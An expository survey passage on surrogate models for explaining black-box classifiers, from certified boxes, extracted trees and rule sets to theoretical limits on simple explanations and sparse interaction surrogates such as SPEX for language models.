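This standard is stricter than average fidelity because one bad input disqualifies a box. However, the experiments used a θ of 0.75, which is lenient. If f gives an applicant a 60% chance of approval and g gives her 40%, the surrogate passes even though it reverses the decision.

The algorithm doubles the box's half-width until a box fails, then repeatedly tries the midpoint between the largest half-width that passed and the smallest that failed. For example, if a box of half-width 1 passes, the algorithm tries 2. If 2 fails, it tries 1.5, and if 1.5 passes, it tries 1.75, and so on for ten rounds. In each round it queries f only in the part of the box it has not already certified.

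No finite number of queries can check every point in a box, so the guarantee is probabilistic. For the simplest version, which draws Q points evenly from the region, the chance of finding a point with fidelity within ε of the minimum is at least

1 − exp(−Q × s)

where s is the share of the region that has such low fidelity. If s is 0.1%, then 1,000 queries miss all the bad points 37% of the time, and 10,000 queries almost never do. But if s is one in a million, 10,000 queries miss them 99% of the time. The analyst doesn't know s, though Dhurandhar and colleagues estimate it from the fidelities they sample. Two more elaborate versions concentrate queries around promising points, and one of them narrows in on the places where fidelity looks worst.

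The first test of Ecertify used an artificial function with a known answer. The correct half-width of the box was 1 divided by the number of features, so it was 0.1 with ten features and 0.001 with 1,000. With ten features and 10,000 queries per round, two of the versions returned 0.1 on average and the third returned 0.117, which is slightly too large. The correct half-width shrinks as features are added because small disagreements on each feature add up at the corners of the box, and the worst corner determines the box's size.

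On real data, LIME's explanations usually held over much larger boxes than SHAP's. SHAP typically matches f exactly at the explained case but generalises less well, so LIME may stay above the fidelity threshold farther from that case even if it is less accurate at the case itself. But for one applicant in HELOC, a home-equity credit data set with 23 features, LIME's fidelity was below the 0.75 threshold even at the applicant's own values, so only SHAP had a valid box.

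Dhurandhar and colleagues also used the boxes to reuse explanations across HELOC, and needed less than 20% of the queries that LIME would have used to explain every case separately. This figure depends on a loose definition of coverage, in which an applicant counts as covered if the 60% of her features that LIME ranked highest fall inside the box. The certificate does not apply to someone whose other features fall outside the box, though fidelity for the covered applicants mostly stayed above the threshold.

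The box has the same half-width on every feature, so the feature on which the surrogate works over the smallest range limits all the others. If the surrogate fails when debt changes by £1,000 but works for any income, the box still restricts income to an equally small range. Dhurandhar and colleagues note that their strategies could be extended to boxes with unequal sides. The objective also doesn't depend on how many real people the box contains, so the largest certified box may contain no applicant except the one at its centre.

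### Global trees

Tree-extraction methods fix the domain at all inputs and usually cap the size of the tree, then optimise average fidelity. Craven and Shavlik's program from 1996, called TREPAN, grows its tree by splitting the most promising leaf first. It gives each leaf a score:

score = (share of inputs that reach the leaf) × (rate of disagreement with f at the leaf)

A leaf that 30% of applicants reach, with 10% disagreement, scores 0.03. A leaf that 5% reach, with 40% disagreement, scores 0.02, so it is split later. This order is sensible for average fidelity, but if the tree reaches its size limit before then, the smaller group is left with a rule that is wrong for two in five of its members, and an average fidelity score would not show this.

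As a tree grows, each leaf contains fewer records, so there is less evidence for choosing the next split. Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, had 404 training patients for a model of diabetes risk. A tree with 31 nodes has 16 leaves, so the average leaf would contain about 25 patients. To get more evidence, they fitted a mixture of bell curves to the patients' data. At every node, they drew 1,000 new inputs from this mixture that satisfied the conditions leading to that node, and labelled them with f.

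This method had higher fidelity than CART, a standard tree-fitting algorithm, on all twelve additional problems. Fidelity was mostly measured by the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed positives and false alarms. For a random forest that predicted prostate cancer, the method scored 0.900 and CART scored 0.818. The gap was much smaller for one that predicted breast cancer, at 0.957 to 0.945. As with other perturbations, a weakness of the new inputs is that each bell curve treats the features as independent.

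Bastani and colleagues prove that, with enough sampled inputs, their tree converges to the one that the same step-by-step procedure would build from unlimited data. The theorem doesn't guarantee that this tree is the best of its size or close to f. One example is the patient who recovers if she takes exactly one of two drugs, when all four combinations are equally common. Splitting on either drug alone gains nothing, and the procedure stops when no split has any gain, so it would return a single leaf that is right half the time. A tree with three splits matches f perfectly.

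Their trees were also only moderately stable. When they extracted ten trees from the diabetes model with 20,000 sampled inputs per node, two trees had the same test at 67% of corresponding nodes on average, so a doctor who received a second tree for the same model would find that about a third of its tests had changed. With an older method that samples from all inputs and discards the unsuitable ones, the tests matched at only 25% of nodes.

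### Rule sets with several aims

BETA, which Lakkaraju and colleagues applied to the depression data, combines several of the competing aims in one objective. Its surrogate is a two-level set of rules. The outer conditions define a region, such as "renters", and the inner rules describe what f does there, such as "refuse if debt is over £4,000". Users can choose the features that define the regions, so a doctor could ask for regions based on exercise and smoking.

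The objective is a weighted sum of five terms. Three are those already mentioned (low disagreement with f, few conditions and wide cover). The other two penalise cases covered by more than one rule and features that appear at both levels. The method also sets hard limits on the number of rules, the number of regions and the length of any condition. Cases that no rule covers get the class that f most often gives to such cases.

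Finding the best rule set is NP-hard, so BETA uses a local search that guarantees a score of about one fifth of the best possible. This guarantee is weaker than it sounds because Lakkaraju and colleagues subtract each penalty from a very large constant to keep every term positive. With 100 candidate conditions at each level, the constant for disagreement is 10,000 times the number of cases, while a set of ten rules can disagree with f at most ten times per case. Even if all ten rules disagreed with f on every case, the set would get 99.9% of the maximum on that term. BETA's results on the depression data are better evidence for the method than this guarantee.

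The weights are also hard to choose, because they trade off quantities with no common unit. Suppose one condition is penalized as much as five disagreements. In a file of 1,000 applicants, a condition that removes three disagreements is not worth adding. In a file of 10,000 similar applicants, the same condition removes about thirty, so it is worth adding. Readers then get longer rules, even though the analyst's view of how much they can take in hasn't changed. BETA lets users set the weights themselves or choose them by cross-validation, which tests candidate settings on held-out data.

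Lakkaraju and the same co-authors followed BETA with MUSE in 2019. It also produces two-level rules, balances fidelity against simplicity and lets readers choose features of interest. On the bail data described earlier, its fidelity fell more than LIME's or SHAP's when the cases came from another state. Optimising several quantities at once therefore does not protect a surrogate against a change in the population.

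### Regional surrogates

A single global surrogate can be wrong about every group it covers. If more debt lowers the score for renters and raises it for homeowners, a linear surrogate may give debt a weight of about zero, which is wrong for both groups. *Context-Adaptive Inference* uses the term "phantom populations" for fits like this, which describe an average case that doesn't exist.

Regional surrogates divide the input space and fit a simple model in each part. Unlike local explanations, the parts cover every input without overlapping. *Leveraging Model-based Trees as Interpretable Surrogate Models for Model Distillation* (Herbinger, Dandl and colleagues, 2023) compares four ways to do this using trees with a linear model in each leaf. Ideally, the splits capture the interactions between features, so each leaf's model needs only a separate effect for each feature.

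They used data generated from the function

f(x1, x2, x3) = x1 + 4x2 + 3x2x3

plus a little noise, with each feature spread evenly between −1 and 1. If we treat this function as the black box and cut x3 into m equal strips, the best linear surrogate in each strip leaves a variance of 1/m² unexplained, out of a total of 6⅔. A reader then has to deal with four numbers per region (a starting value and three weights) and m − 1 cut-off points.

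| Regions | R² | Numbers to read |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.850 | 4 |
| 2 | 0.963 | 9 |
| 4 | 0.991 | 19 |
| 8 | 0.998 | 39 |

Every surrogate in the table is linear, and by the usual measures a three-feature linear model is about as readable as a surrogate can be. But the last row has eight of them, and the reader has to work out which one applies, whereas the original formula contains only three numbers. Splitting the domain has moved the complexity from the surrogate to the list of regions.

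Herbinger and colleagues' experiments followed the same pattern. Their black box was a boosted-tree model. SLIM, one of the four methods, tried every possible split and kept the best one if it reduced the error by at least a set fraction. Lowering that fraction raised the average number of regions from 2.3 to 7.3 and then to 14.3, and raised R² on test data from 0.963 to 0.981 and then to 0.991. Most of the gain came from the first split, and later splits gave readers many more regions to read but added little fidelity.

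Splitting works much better when f changes abruptly. In a second test, a yes-or-no feature and a cut-off on another feature divided the inputs into four groups, each with its own linear formula. SLIM and another method, GUIDE, produced exactly four regions every time at the setting shown. The other two methods tended to split on the wrong feature and produced many more regions, with worse fidelity.

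These methods don't fix the number of regions, and it can vary a lot by chance. At the middle setting in the first test, SLIM produced between 2 and 14 regions over 100 repetitions with fresh data. Two analysts with equally good samples could therefore produce explanations of very different lengths. *ExplainReduce* avoids this by fixing the number of local models in advance and choosing the best set of that size.

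### Additive surrogates with a few interactions

For smooth interactions, Herbinger and colleagues suggest considering an additive model with a small number of pairs, known as a GA2M. It has the form

g(x) = (a curve for each feature, added up) + (a surface for each chosen pair, added up)

The analyst fixes the number of pairs and the domain, normally all inputs, and fits the curves and surfaces to f's outputs. For the function above, one pair is enough for a perfect surrogate without regions. One pair can also represent the rule about taking exactly one of two drugs, on which an additive surrogate without pairs fails completely.

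A pair takes more effort to read than a single feature. If the analyst divides each feature into ten bands, the curve for one feature has ten values and the surface for a pair has 100. Five features and three pairs would give a reader 350 values, although they are easier to take in from a graph than from a table. Pairs also make it harder to attribute an effect to one feature, since a feature that appears in two pairs contributes to the output through its own curve and both surfaces.

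The remaining error comes from pairs the analyst left out and from interactions among three or more features. In the worst case, these account for all the variation in f. Suppose f checks three conditions and approves an application when an odd number of them hold, and all eight combinations are equally common. Any two conditions give no information about the decision, so the best surrogate built from pairs is a constant, but a tree with eight leaves would match f exactly. Trees suit sharp rules that depend on several features at once, while additive surrogates work better for smooth effects that involve one or two.

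### What each method leaves free

The published scores for these methods aren't comparable, because they come from different black boxes, data sets and definitions of fidelity. Most also date from 2018 or earlier. The choice of method depends more on whether the reader can leave fidelity, comprehensibility or domain size unconstrained. An applicant who wants to know whether an explanation will still hold after she pays off some debt needs a stated domain, which Anchors and Ecertify provide and LIME does not. An auditor worried about a small group of applicants should check a global tree's fidelity for that group separately before relying on it.

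| Method | Fixed | Optimised | Left free |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | Number of features, kernel width | Fidelity, weighted towards the explained case | The region where the surrogate is accurate enough to use |
| Anchors | Minimum precision, constant surrogate | Coverage | Length of the rule |
| Ecertify | The surrogate, minimum fidelity at every point | Width of the box | Number of real cases in the box |
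| TREPAN and Bastani and colleagues' trees | Domain (all inputs), maximum tree size | Average fidelity | Fidelity for small groups |
| BETA and MUSE | Limits on the size of the rule set | Weighted mix of fidelity, simplicity and clear, non-overlapping rules | The balance that the weights produce |
| Model-based trees | Domain (all inputs), type of model in each region, minimum gain from a split | Fidelity | Number of regions |
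| Additive surrogates with pairs | Domain (all inputs), number of pairs | Fidelity | Error from omitted pairs and higher-order interactions |

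## What has been proved about the limits of simple surrogates

Some black boxes have no surrogate that is short, faithful and valid for every input. Most of the proofs concern either the hardest black box of some type or one chosen at random, and a model trained on real data may be much easier to simplify.

### Counting the possible surrogates

A black box with ten yes-or-no features has 1,024 possible inputs. If a separate coin toss fixed its answer to each input, there is almost never a much shorter description of the black box than the list of its answers, which takes 1,024 bits.

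A surrogate that may be wrong on some inputs can be shorter, because one surrogate can then stand in for many black boxes. With m inputs, there are 2^m possible black boxes. About 2^(m × H(e)) of them differ from any given surrogate on at most a share e of the inputs (for e up to a half), where H is the binary entropy:

H(e) = −e log₂(e) − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e)

Dividing the first number by the second gives the number of surrogates an analyst would need to have one close enough to every black box. Picking one out of that many takes about

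m × (1 − H(e)) bits

This is a basic result of rate-distortion theory, which Claude Shannon developed to work out how much people can compress a message if they tolerate some errors. The table applies the result to the 1,024 inputs. Its last column converts bits into tests in a decision tree, using the bound of at most 2 × 80^k trees with k tests on ten yes-or-no features.

| Fidelity | Bits needed | Fewest tests in a tree |
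|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 75% | 193 | about 30 |
| 90% | 544 | about 86 |
| 99% | 941 | about 149 |

Even 75% fidelity takes more tests than most people would want to read. But if the analyst fixes five of the ten features, only 32 inputs remain, and she can achieve perfect fidelity by listing every answer in 32 bits. Stating which features she fixed, and at what values, takes another 13 bits. The total of 45 bits is less than a quarter of what 75% fidelity requires on the full domain, but the explanation covers only 3% of inputs.

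The formula includes all three quantities in the trade-off, with m as the domain size, e as the loss of fidelity and the number of bits as a stand-in for complexity. However, it describes black boxes that have no pattern, and a trained model is useful only because it has patterns. A lender trusts f with next year's applicants because it expects people with similar finances to behave similarly. The formula may be fairly accurate for the parts of a model that have memorised noise, but it greatly overstates the length of a surrogate for a model that mostly follows a few regularities.

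*The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) proves that, for random black boxes, nearly every surrogate up to about 18% of the length of the full list is wrong on at least a quarter of inputs. This threshold is close to the 19% that the formula gives. The paper claims the same error for nearly every surrogate shorter than the full list, which can't be right, because a surrogate could store the correct answers for 90% of the inputs and give one constant answer for the rest. It would then match the black box on about 95% of inputs.

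### Smooth black boxes

Many models give outputs that change gradually, which makes them easier to approximate than coin tosses. Suppose f has d features, its inputs fill a cube of side s, and its output changes by at most L for each unit of distance. Let e now be the largest error the analyst accepts on any input. In 1959 the mathematicians Andrei Kolmogorov and Vladimir Tikhomirov showed that, for the hardest functions of this kind, the length of the description grows like

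(L × s / e)^d

The analyst can achieve this growth rate by cutting the cube into small cells and recording one value for each. She needs roughly Ls/e cells along each side, and each value takes only a few bits to record because neighbouring cells have similar values.

A nearly matching lower bound comes from flat functions with a small bump in every cell of a d-dimensional cube of side s. Each bump points up or down and is slightly taller than e. Two such functions that differ in even one bump are more than 2e apart at that bump, so no surrogate can be within e of both. The surrogate's description therefore needs one bit per bump. A bump with slope L and height e is 2e/L wide, so about (Ls/2e)^d of them fit in the cube, and the description needs about that many bits.

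The table counts the bumps for a slope limit of 1.

| Features | Side 1, error 0.05 | Side 0.5, error 0.05 | Side 1, error 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 bits | 25 bits | 25 bits |
| 5 | 100,000 bits | 3,125 bits | 3,125 bits |
| 10 | 10 billion bits | 9.8 million bits | 9.8 million bits |

Halving the width of the domain reduces the complexity a surrogate needs by exactly as much as doubling the permitted error e, and the reduction is larger when there are more features. If the domain is so narrow that the model being explained, f, varies by no more than 2e across it, a constant surrogate is enough.

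These figures also describe the worst case, which most trained models can't reach. A network with a million 32-bit weights can be written in 32 million bits, so it can't be one of the functions that need 10 billion bits. If f depends on only three features, the exponent is three, however many features the data set has. Rao adds that the exponent can fall when the real inputs lie close to a surface of lower dimension. For data with 1,000 features near a ten-dimensional surface, it would be ten. But a surrogate built this way has no guarantee away from the surface, where perturbations often land.

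Rao also gives a lower limit on the error for every function that satisfies the slope condition, but the limit fails for a constant function, which satisfies the condition and has a perfect constant surrogate. Another of Rao's theorems implies that local surrogates avoid the exponential growth. Its proof works for neighbourhoods narrow enough for a single constant, but for wider ones it omits the storage needed for the value in each cell. A smaller domain helps by reducing s, but it doesn't change the exponent.

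### The complexity gap and the regulatory trilemma

Rao's main result, the complexity gap theorem, uses Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that computes a function. If the shortest program for g is shorter than the shortest program for f, then g and f must disagree on at least one input. The proof is that if they agreed on every input, the shortest program for g would also compute f, which is impossible because it is shorter than any program that computes f.

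This nearly restates the definition, and it guarantees only one disagreement, which could be on an input that never occurs. It is also hard to apply, because no general procedure can calculate Kolmogorov complexity. A network with millions of weights might compute a rule as short as "approve anyone who earns over £35,000", and the analyst can't find out whether a trained network has such a short equivalent.

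Program length is also a poor measure of comprehensibility. The functions that scramble passwords have short programs, but nobody can predict their outputs by looking at the inputs.

From this theorem, Rao derives a trilemma for regulators, who cannot have unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can interpret and negligible error all at once. If a model is more complex than people can understand, any explanation they can understand must be wrong somewhere. Rao concludes that regulators must limit the complexity of models, tolerate some error or give up on human interpretation.

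The weakest step in the argument is Rao's claim that the error stops being negligible as the model becomes more complex. The bound behind this claim concerns the error on the worst input and does not grow with complexity. A surrogate that was wrong about only one applicant in a billion would be consistent with the theorem, and most regulators would accept it. The trilemma is convincing for a regulator who demands a correct explanation of every possible decision, but much less so for one who cares about average fidelity.

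It also leaves out domain size. A regulator could allow complex models and require short, accurate explanations if each explanation comes with a statement of where it holds. Rao comes close to this elsewhere in the paper by proposing requirements that specify the part of the input space relevant to each purpose.

### An explanation that works in one place and fails in another

The "no free lunch" theorem of Han and colleagues, described earlier, makes the weaker assumption that no surrogate in the chosen simple class matches f everywhere, which is true for almost every trained model. The theorem also gives a lower bound on the error. In some neighbourhood, every explanation from that class has an error at least as large as the smallest worst-case error that any surrogate in the class can achieve over all inputs.

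For the function f(x) = x³ − x on inputs between −3 and 3, the smallest maximum error any straight line can achieve is 6.75. The line fitted between −0.5 and 0.5, which had an R² of 0.99 there, is off by about 27 at x = 3.

The theorem places no limit on how far away or how small the second neighbourhood is, so that neighbourhood might contain only inputs that nobody will ever submit. The theorem therefore doesn't show that any particular explanation fails for anyone who might use it.

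Han and colleagues' experiment is more informative about practice. They trained a neural network to predict life expectancy from 20 facts about a country, and explained 100 of its predictions with seven methods. They then altered the features that each method ranked as least important, which should barely change the prediction if the ranking is good. Which methods did best depended largely on how the researchers altered the features. When they set the features to zero, the best were the five methods that scale features down or switch them off, including LIME. When they added random noise instead, the best were SmoothGrad and plain gradients, which are based on small changes around the case.

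### A black box that defeats linear surrogates

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg give an example in which every linear surrogate has either low fidelity or a tiny domain. The data lie on three nested spheres. The black box gives one label to the middle sphere and the opposite label to the other two. The explained case is on the outer sphere, and the domain is a ball that contains it. They prove that any linear surrogate then has either a local loss of at least 1/6 or a domain that contains at most 3^(1−d) of the data, where d is the number of features. This limit is 1.2% of the data for five features, 0.005% for ten and less than one part in a quintillion for forty.

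The proof pairs each point on the middle sphere with its nearest point on a neighbouring sphere. The black box gives the two points opposite labels, so the surrogate labels both correctly only if its flat boundary passes between them. But the spheres are curved and extremely close together, so unless the domain is tiny, a flat boundary can separate only a small share of the pairs. The surrogate gives both points in each remaining pair the same label, so it mislabels one of them.

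One step in the printed proof reverses an inequality. The step relies on a cap reaching 60 degrees from its centre covering at most 3^(1−d) of a sphere in d dimensions, but in five dimensions such a cap covers about 16%, not 1.2%. The theorem still holds because a flat boundary also fails on much narrower caps.

A more serious problem is that the black box is so unusual. With ten features, the outer and middle spheres are about three millionths of a radius apart, and the inner sphere is closer still. If a lender's model behaved like this, an applicant could reverse the decision by raising all her features by three parts in a million, or nine pence on an income of £31,000. Trained models can be sensitive to tiny changes, but it would be strange if almost every real applicant had a nearly identical counterpart who got the opposite decision.

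The theorem also covers only linear surrogates on balls, which restrict every feature at once. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg believe that explanations of image classifiers have very small domains in practice too, since people can learn little about other photographs from a map of the important pixels in one. This is plausible, but they argue it from published examples and did not measure any domains.

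### The cost of auditing

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg consider an auditor who receives a random sample of cases, each with the black box's decision and a local explanation, but cannot query the black box. She wants to know what share of the explanations have a local loss above some limit. They prove that the number of cases she needs grows roughly as 1/λ, where λ is the smallest local mass of any explanation.

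She can succeed with about that many by splitting the sample in two and using the cases in one half to test the explanations in the other. To test an explanation on 60 cases inside its domain, she needs a sample of about 1,000 if the explanation's local mass is 6%, and about 1.2 million if it is 3^(−9), the limit in the spheres example with ten features.

The harder part of the proof shows that no auditing method can avoid this requirement, even by combining weak evidence from thousands of domains with only one or two cases each. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove this by constructing random black boxes for which a handful of cases from one domain gives no information about whether that domain's explanation is good. With too few cases, any auditing method gives a wrong estimate at least a third of the time for some black box and explanations, even when the explanations are as simple as anchors.

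The result holds for almost any data with a continuous feature such as income, but it again assumes a worst-case black box. That assumption is reasonable here, because the lender chooses both the model and the explanations, and may have something to hide. An auditor might need far fewer cases if the lender is honest and the model is smooth, but she can't know that in advance.

The most practical solution is to let the auditor query the black box, as the lender's own analyst can. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that auditing needs a third party with more access to the model. A successful audit would show only that the surrogates match the decisions, since a faithful explanation can still mislead in other ways.

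### What a reader can conclude about other cases

In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) ask what someone can deduce from an explanation that they couldn't deduce from the decision alone. Suppose a loan applicant knows what type of model the lender uses and that it refused her. Many models fit those facts, and the explanation rules some of them out. Günther and colleagues call the explanation informative if, on some large enough random sample of other applicants, there is a chance that the remaining models can produce fewer patterns of decisions than were possible before the explanation.

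Common types of explanation have been shown to be uninformative when the model can be arbitrarily complex, but informative when the reader knows that the model is simple.

| Explanation | Uninformative for | Informative for |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient (the slope of f at the case) | All differentiable functions, even with a limit on their slope | Functions whose slope is limited and can't change too fast |
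| SHAP | Trees of any depth | Trees up to a known depth |
| Anchor with precision below 100% | Trees of any depth | Trees up to a known depth |
| Counterfactual that may not be the closest | Trees of any depth, continuous functions | Trees up to a known depth |

The proofs for complex models all rely on the fact that such a model can be changed in one region without changing elsewhere. For gradients, given any model and any finite sample of other applicants, the model can be changed in a region around the explained case that is small enough to contain nobody in the sample. This change can produce any gradient at the explained case while every decision in the sample stays the same, so the gradient provides no information about those decisions. The result also holds for any finite number of explanations, although the proof for anchors requires that the anchors don't overlap.

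Anchors with a precision of exactly 100% and counterfactuals that are certain to be the closest are informative even for arbitrarily deep trees. Each guarantees the decision throughout a region, so the key property seems to be guaranteed fidelity over a domain. But such guarantees are hard to get. Practical methods search for a nearby counterfactual without proving that it is the closest, and queries alone can't prove that an anchor is perfect.

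The negative results depend on requiring certainty. Suppose an anchor states the rule "renters who owe more than £4,000 are refused", with a precision of 95%. A deep enough tree could approve the next 20 such renters and still refuse 95% of them overall, so the applicant can't rule that out. But if the 20 are a random sample, the chance that all of them are approved is about one in 10²⁶. An explanation can therefore be uninformative in the formal sense and still be very good evidence. Günther and colleagues leave an extension to high-probability conclusions for future work.

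The positive results are similarly weak. An explanation counts as informative if it restricts the model's decisions in any region that contains data, however little. For trees of depth K, the proof requires a sample large enough to use up all 2^K leaves, or about 1,000 applicants for a depth of ten and a billion for a depth of thirty. Every real tree has a finite depth, but learning that the lender's tree had a depth of thirty would tell a reader almost nothing.

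Their practical recommendation still seems right. A lender that gives an applicant a gradient should also tell her how quickly it can change. Otherwise, she has no secure basis for applying the gradient to even a slightly different case.

### When a small tree is enough

Bressan, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2024), in *A Theory of Interpretable Approximations*, study when a global tree can approximate a classifier well. They fix a set of simple tests, such as cut-offs on single features, and ask how deep a tree built from those tests has to be. They prove that exactly one of three things is true:

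- For some data distribution, no tree reaches the desired accuracy, whatever its depth.
- Trees can reach any accuracy on any distribution, but no formula based on the accuracy alone limits the depth they need.
- There is a fixed depth that is enough for every accuracy and every distribution.

This holds as long as the tests have a bounded VC dimension, which limits how many inputs they can sort in every possible way. Surprisingly, there is no case between the last two. If a classifier can be matched to any required accuracy, such as 90%, 99% or 99.9%, by trees that deepen as the requirement rises, and this works for all distributions, then trees of some fixed depth can do the same.

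The argument for a fixed depth first supposes that trees of some small depth can beat a coin toss by a set margin on every distribution. Then a majority vote among a limited number of them is right on every input in any finite sample, and attaching the trees end to end turns the vote into a single tree. If no small depth works for every distribution, then each depth has a distribution on which its trees fail to beat a coin toss by that margin. Mixing these distributions, with weights of a half, a quarter, an eighth and so on, produces a single distribution for which no fixed depth is enough.

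Bressan and colleagues illustrate the cases with a disk. If the tests can only be vertical lines, no tree can approximate the disk on every distribution. If the tests can be any straight lines, a tree can surround the disk with a polygon, but the polygon needs more sides as the data concentrate near the disk's edge.

If an empty ring surrounds the disk, the analyst needs only a polygon whose edges lie within the ring. She needs eight sides if the ring's width is 10% of the disk's radius, 23 if it is 1%, and 71 if it is 0.1%. In effect, she has shrunk the domain by leaving out the inputs closest to the boundary, and a short surrogate matches f perfectly on the rest. In the lender's case, the excluded inputs would be the borderline applicants.

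A fixed depth can still be large. A vote among 100 trees of depth three becomes a tree of depth 300. When the number of possible inputs is finite, as in any computer, and the tests can tell them apart, some fixed depth is always enough. The random black box with ten yes-or-no features has a perfect tree of depth ten, but that tree can need up to 1,023 tests. For a trained model, the size of the fixed depth therefore matters more than its existence, and the theorem does not give that size. The best tree may also differ between distributions, and Bressan and colleagues don't address how to find it.

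Li, Nagarajan, Plumb and Talwalkar (2021), cited by Bressan and colleagues, studied whether local surrogates fitted to a sample remain faithful on new inputs. Their guarantee is better for surrogates that fit large neighbourhoods, because these neighbourhoods overlap and each sampled input helps to test many surrogates. An analyst can benefit from this only if f is regular enough for a simple surrogate to fit a large neighbourhood.

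### The cost of finding the shortest explanation

A short explanation may exist but be hard to find. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) studies sets of features that are sufficient to justify a decision. A set is sufficient for an applicant if fixing those features at her values while the others vary keeps the decision the same with at least a chosen probability. An anchor is a practical version of this idea.

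Finding such sets is NP-hard, so if the famous conjecture P ≠ NP is true, no algorithm can always do it in a reasonable time. Bassan and colleagues report earlier proofs that the problem is NP-hard even when the black box is a decision tree, and even if the analyst only wants a set from which she can't remove anything. For neural networks and tree ensembles, they prove that no efficient algorithm can even guarantee a set within a fixed multiple of the smallest size.

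The problem is hard partly because adding a feature can make a local explanation worse. Suppose f approves only renters without debt, and all four combinations of renting and debt are equally common. An applicant who rents and has debt is refused. If the explanation fixes none of her features, f refuses 75% of the applicants it covers, but if it fixes only the fact that she rents, f refuses 50%. An algorithm that removes features one at a time can therefore get stuck at an explanation that removing any single feature would break but removing several would not.

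Bassan and colleagues prove that this can't happen with global explanations, which average over all applicants. In the same example, if nothing is known about an applicant, there is a 62.5% chance that another applicant drawn at random gets the same decision. Knowing whether she rents raises the average chance to 75%. Adding features never lowers this average, so removing them one at a time always ends at a set from which nothing more can be removed. On a fixed data set, this process takes a reasonable time for any model that produces its outputs quickly, including a neural network. The result may not be the smallest possible set, and a list of features doesn't show how f uses them.

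NP-hardness is about worst-case models as the number of features grows, so it is less of an obstacle when the analyst wants a very sparse explanation. With 40 features and a limit of five, there are only 760,099 possible sets, and a computer can estimate how well each one works by sampling. With 1,000 features, as in a text where each word is a feature, there are over eight trillion sets of five, and the analyst has to rely on a search that may miss the best one.

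## Sparse surrogates for language models

A 1,000-word text has eight trillion possible sets of five words, but it is a short prompt for a language model. These models write by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) from all the tokens before it, often many thousands.

Words also interact more than the facts on a loan application do. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a film review containing the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress". Methods that score each word separately treat "never" and "fails" as positive, which is misleading because each is positive only when combined with the other.

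Texts have no natural neighbourhood either. An income of £30,900 is close to one of £31,000, but deleting the single word "never" from the review reverses its meaning, and a paraphrase can preserve that meaning even if it changes every word.

Researchers have adapted surrogates to language models in two ways. Some surrogates approximate how the output depends on the words in one prompt, and others approximate the model's internal activity.

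### Surrogates for the words in a prompt

Most methods of the first type avoid the neighbourhood problem by masking, which means replacing some of the words in a prompt with a blank token. The domain is then every masked version of that prompt. A 100-word prompt has about 10³⁰ masked versions, but the domain is still narrow because none of them contains new words.

The surrogate also needs a number to predict. For a written answer, Kang and colleagues use the probability the model assigns to its original answer given the masked prompt. The surrogate can therefore show which words made that answer likely, but not what the model would have written instead.

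Here is an invented example of a model that scores how positive the film review is.

| Visible words | Model's score | Best additive surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| "never" and "fails" | 4 | 1.5 |
| "fails" only | −4 | −1.5 |
| "never" only | −2 | 0.5 |
| Neither | 0 | −2.5 |

The additive surrogate starts at −0.5. It adds 1.5 if "never" is visible and subtracts 1.5 if it is missing, and it adds or subtracts 0.5 for "fails" in the same way. Both words look positive, but the R² is only 0.29. The surrogate becomes exact with one more term, which adds 2.5 if both words are visible or both are missing and subtracts 2.5 if only one is visible.

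SPEX builds its surrogate from terms like these. Each term has a weight and a set of words, and the surrogate adds the weight if an even number of those words are missing and subtracts it if the number is odd. A prompt of n words has 2ⁿ possible terms. Kang and colleagues assume that only a few have large weights, and find them as follows:

1. Choose masks in a pattern that sorts all the terms into 256 groups, so that the model's outputs reveal the total weight of each group. If few terms matter, many groups contain only one large term.
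2. Switch a chosen selection of words between visible and missing in every mask, and query the model again. A group's total changes sign if its large term contains an odd number of the switched words.
3. Repeat this with selections taken from an error-correcting code, which engineers use to repair garbled messages. The pattern of sign changes identifies the words in the large term, even if the small terms in the group have corrupted a few of the signs.
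4. Do the same with two other groupings. Subtract each term found from the groups that contain it, which may leave another large term on its own, and continue until no more appear.

For a prompt of 93 to 215 words, this takes 31,488 queries. Testing every term of up to five words would take far more, since a 100-word prompt has about 79 million of them. The number of queries grows slowly with prompt length, reaching 43,008 for prompts of 974 to 1,992 words, but that is still a lot to explain one output.

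The table compares SPEX with LIME on film reviews, questions about a paragraph, and questions that require facts from several articles. For the articles, the researchers masked whole sentences instead of words.

| Task | Length | Terms kept by SPEX | R² of SPEX | R² of LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 8–15 words | 370 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Film reviews | 64–127 words | 118 | 0.87 | 0.66 |
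| Film reviews | 1,024–2,047 words | 82 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| Paragraph | 256–511 words | 57 | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| Several articles | 64–127 sentences | 73 | 0.63 | 0.53 |

Interactions improve fidelity in every row, but by only 0.05 for the longer paragraphs. The surrogates for the longest reviews have far fewer terms than the reviews have words, but still explain about 70% of the variance.

Almost none of the test inputs behind these scores resemble the original prompt. Each test mask removes about half of the text at random, so for a 100-word prompt, 99.8% of test masks remove between 35 and 65 words. As in Burger's experiment with the two crescents, the average could hide poor agreement near the original prompt, the case the reader cares about.

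Kang and colleagues also checked the surrogate against an edit that a person might actually make. They gave Llama 3.2 3B, a small language model, an altered version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the people on the track. The model answered correctly only 11.8% of the time. The last sentence of the prompt was an irrelevant remark about not having stretched, and many of its words counted against the correct answer in SPEX's surrogate. Deleting that sentence raised accuracy to 20.8%. This is only one prompt, but the surrogate correctly predicted the direction of the change.

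### Fewer queries and shorter explanations

Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) reduced the number of queries in *ProxySPEX* by using the fact that large interactions usually come with smaller ones among the same features. When they dropped one feature from an important term, the remaining set was also important over 80% of the time, for both film reviews and captioned images. Their method queries the model on random masks, fits boosted trees to the outputs, converts the trees into the kind of terms SPEX uses, and keeps the largest terms.

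Trees suit this pattern because they add features one at a time, so they tend to find a set of three words by first finding one or two of them. ProxySPEX matched SPEX's fidelity with about a tenth of the queries. But its boosted trees did badly in simulations where sets of five features mattered and their subsets did not. Tree-extraction methods have the same weakness with the two drugs.

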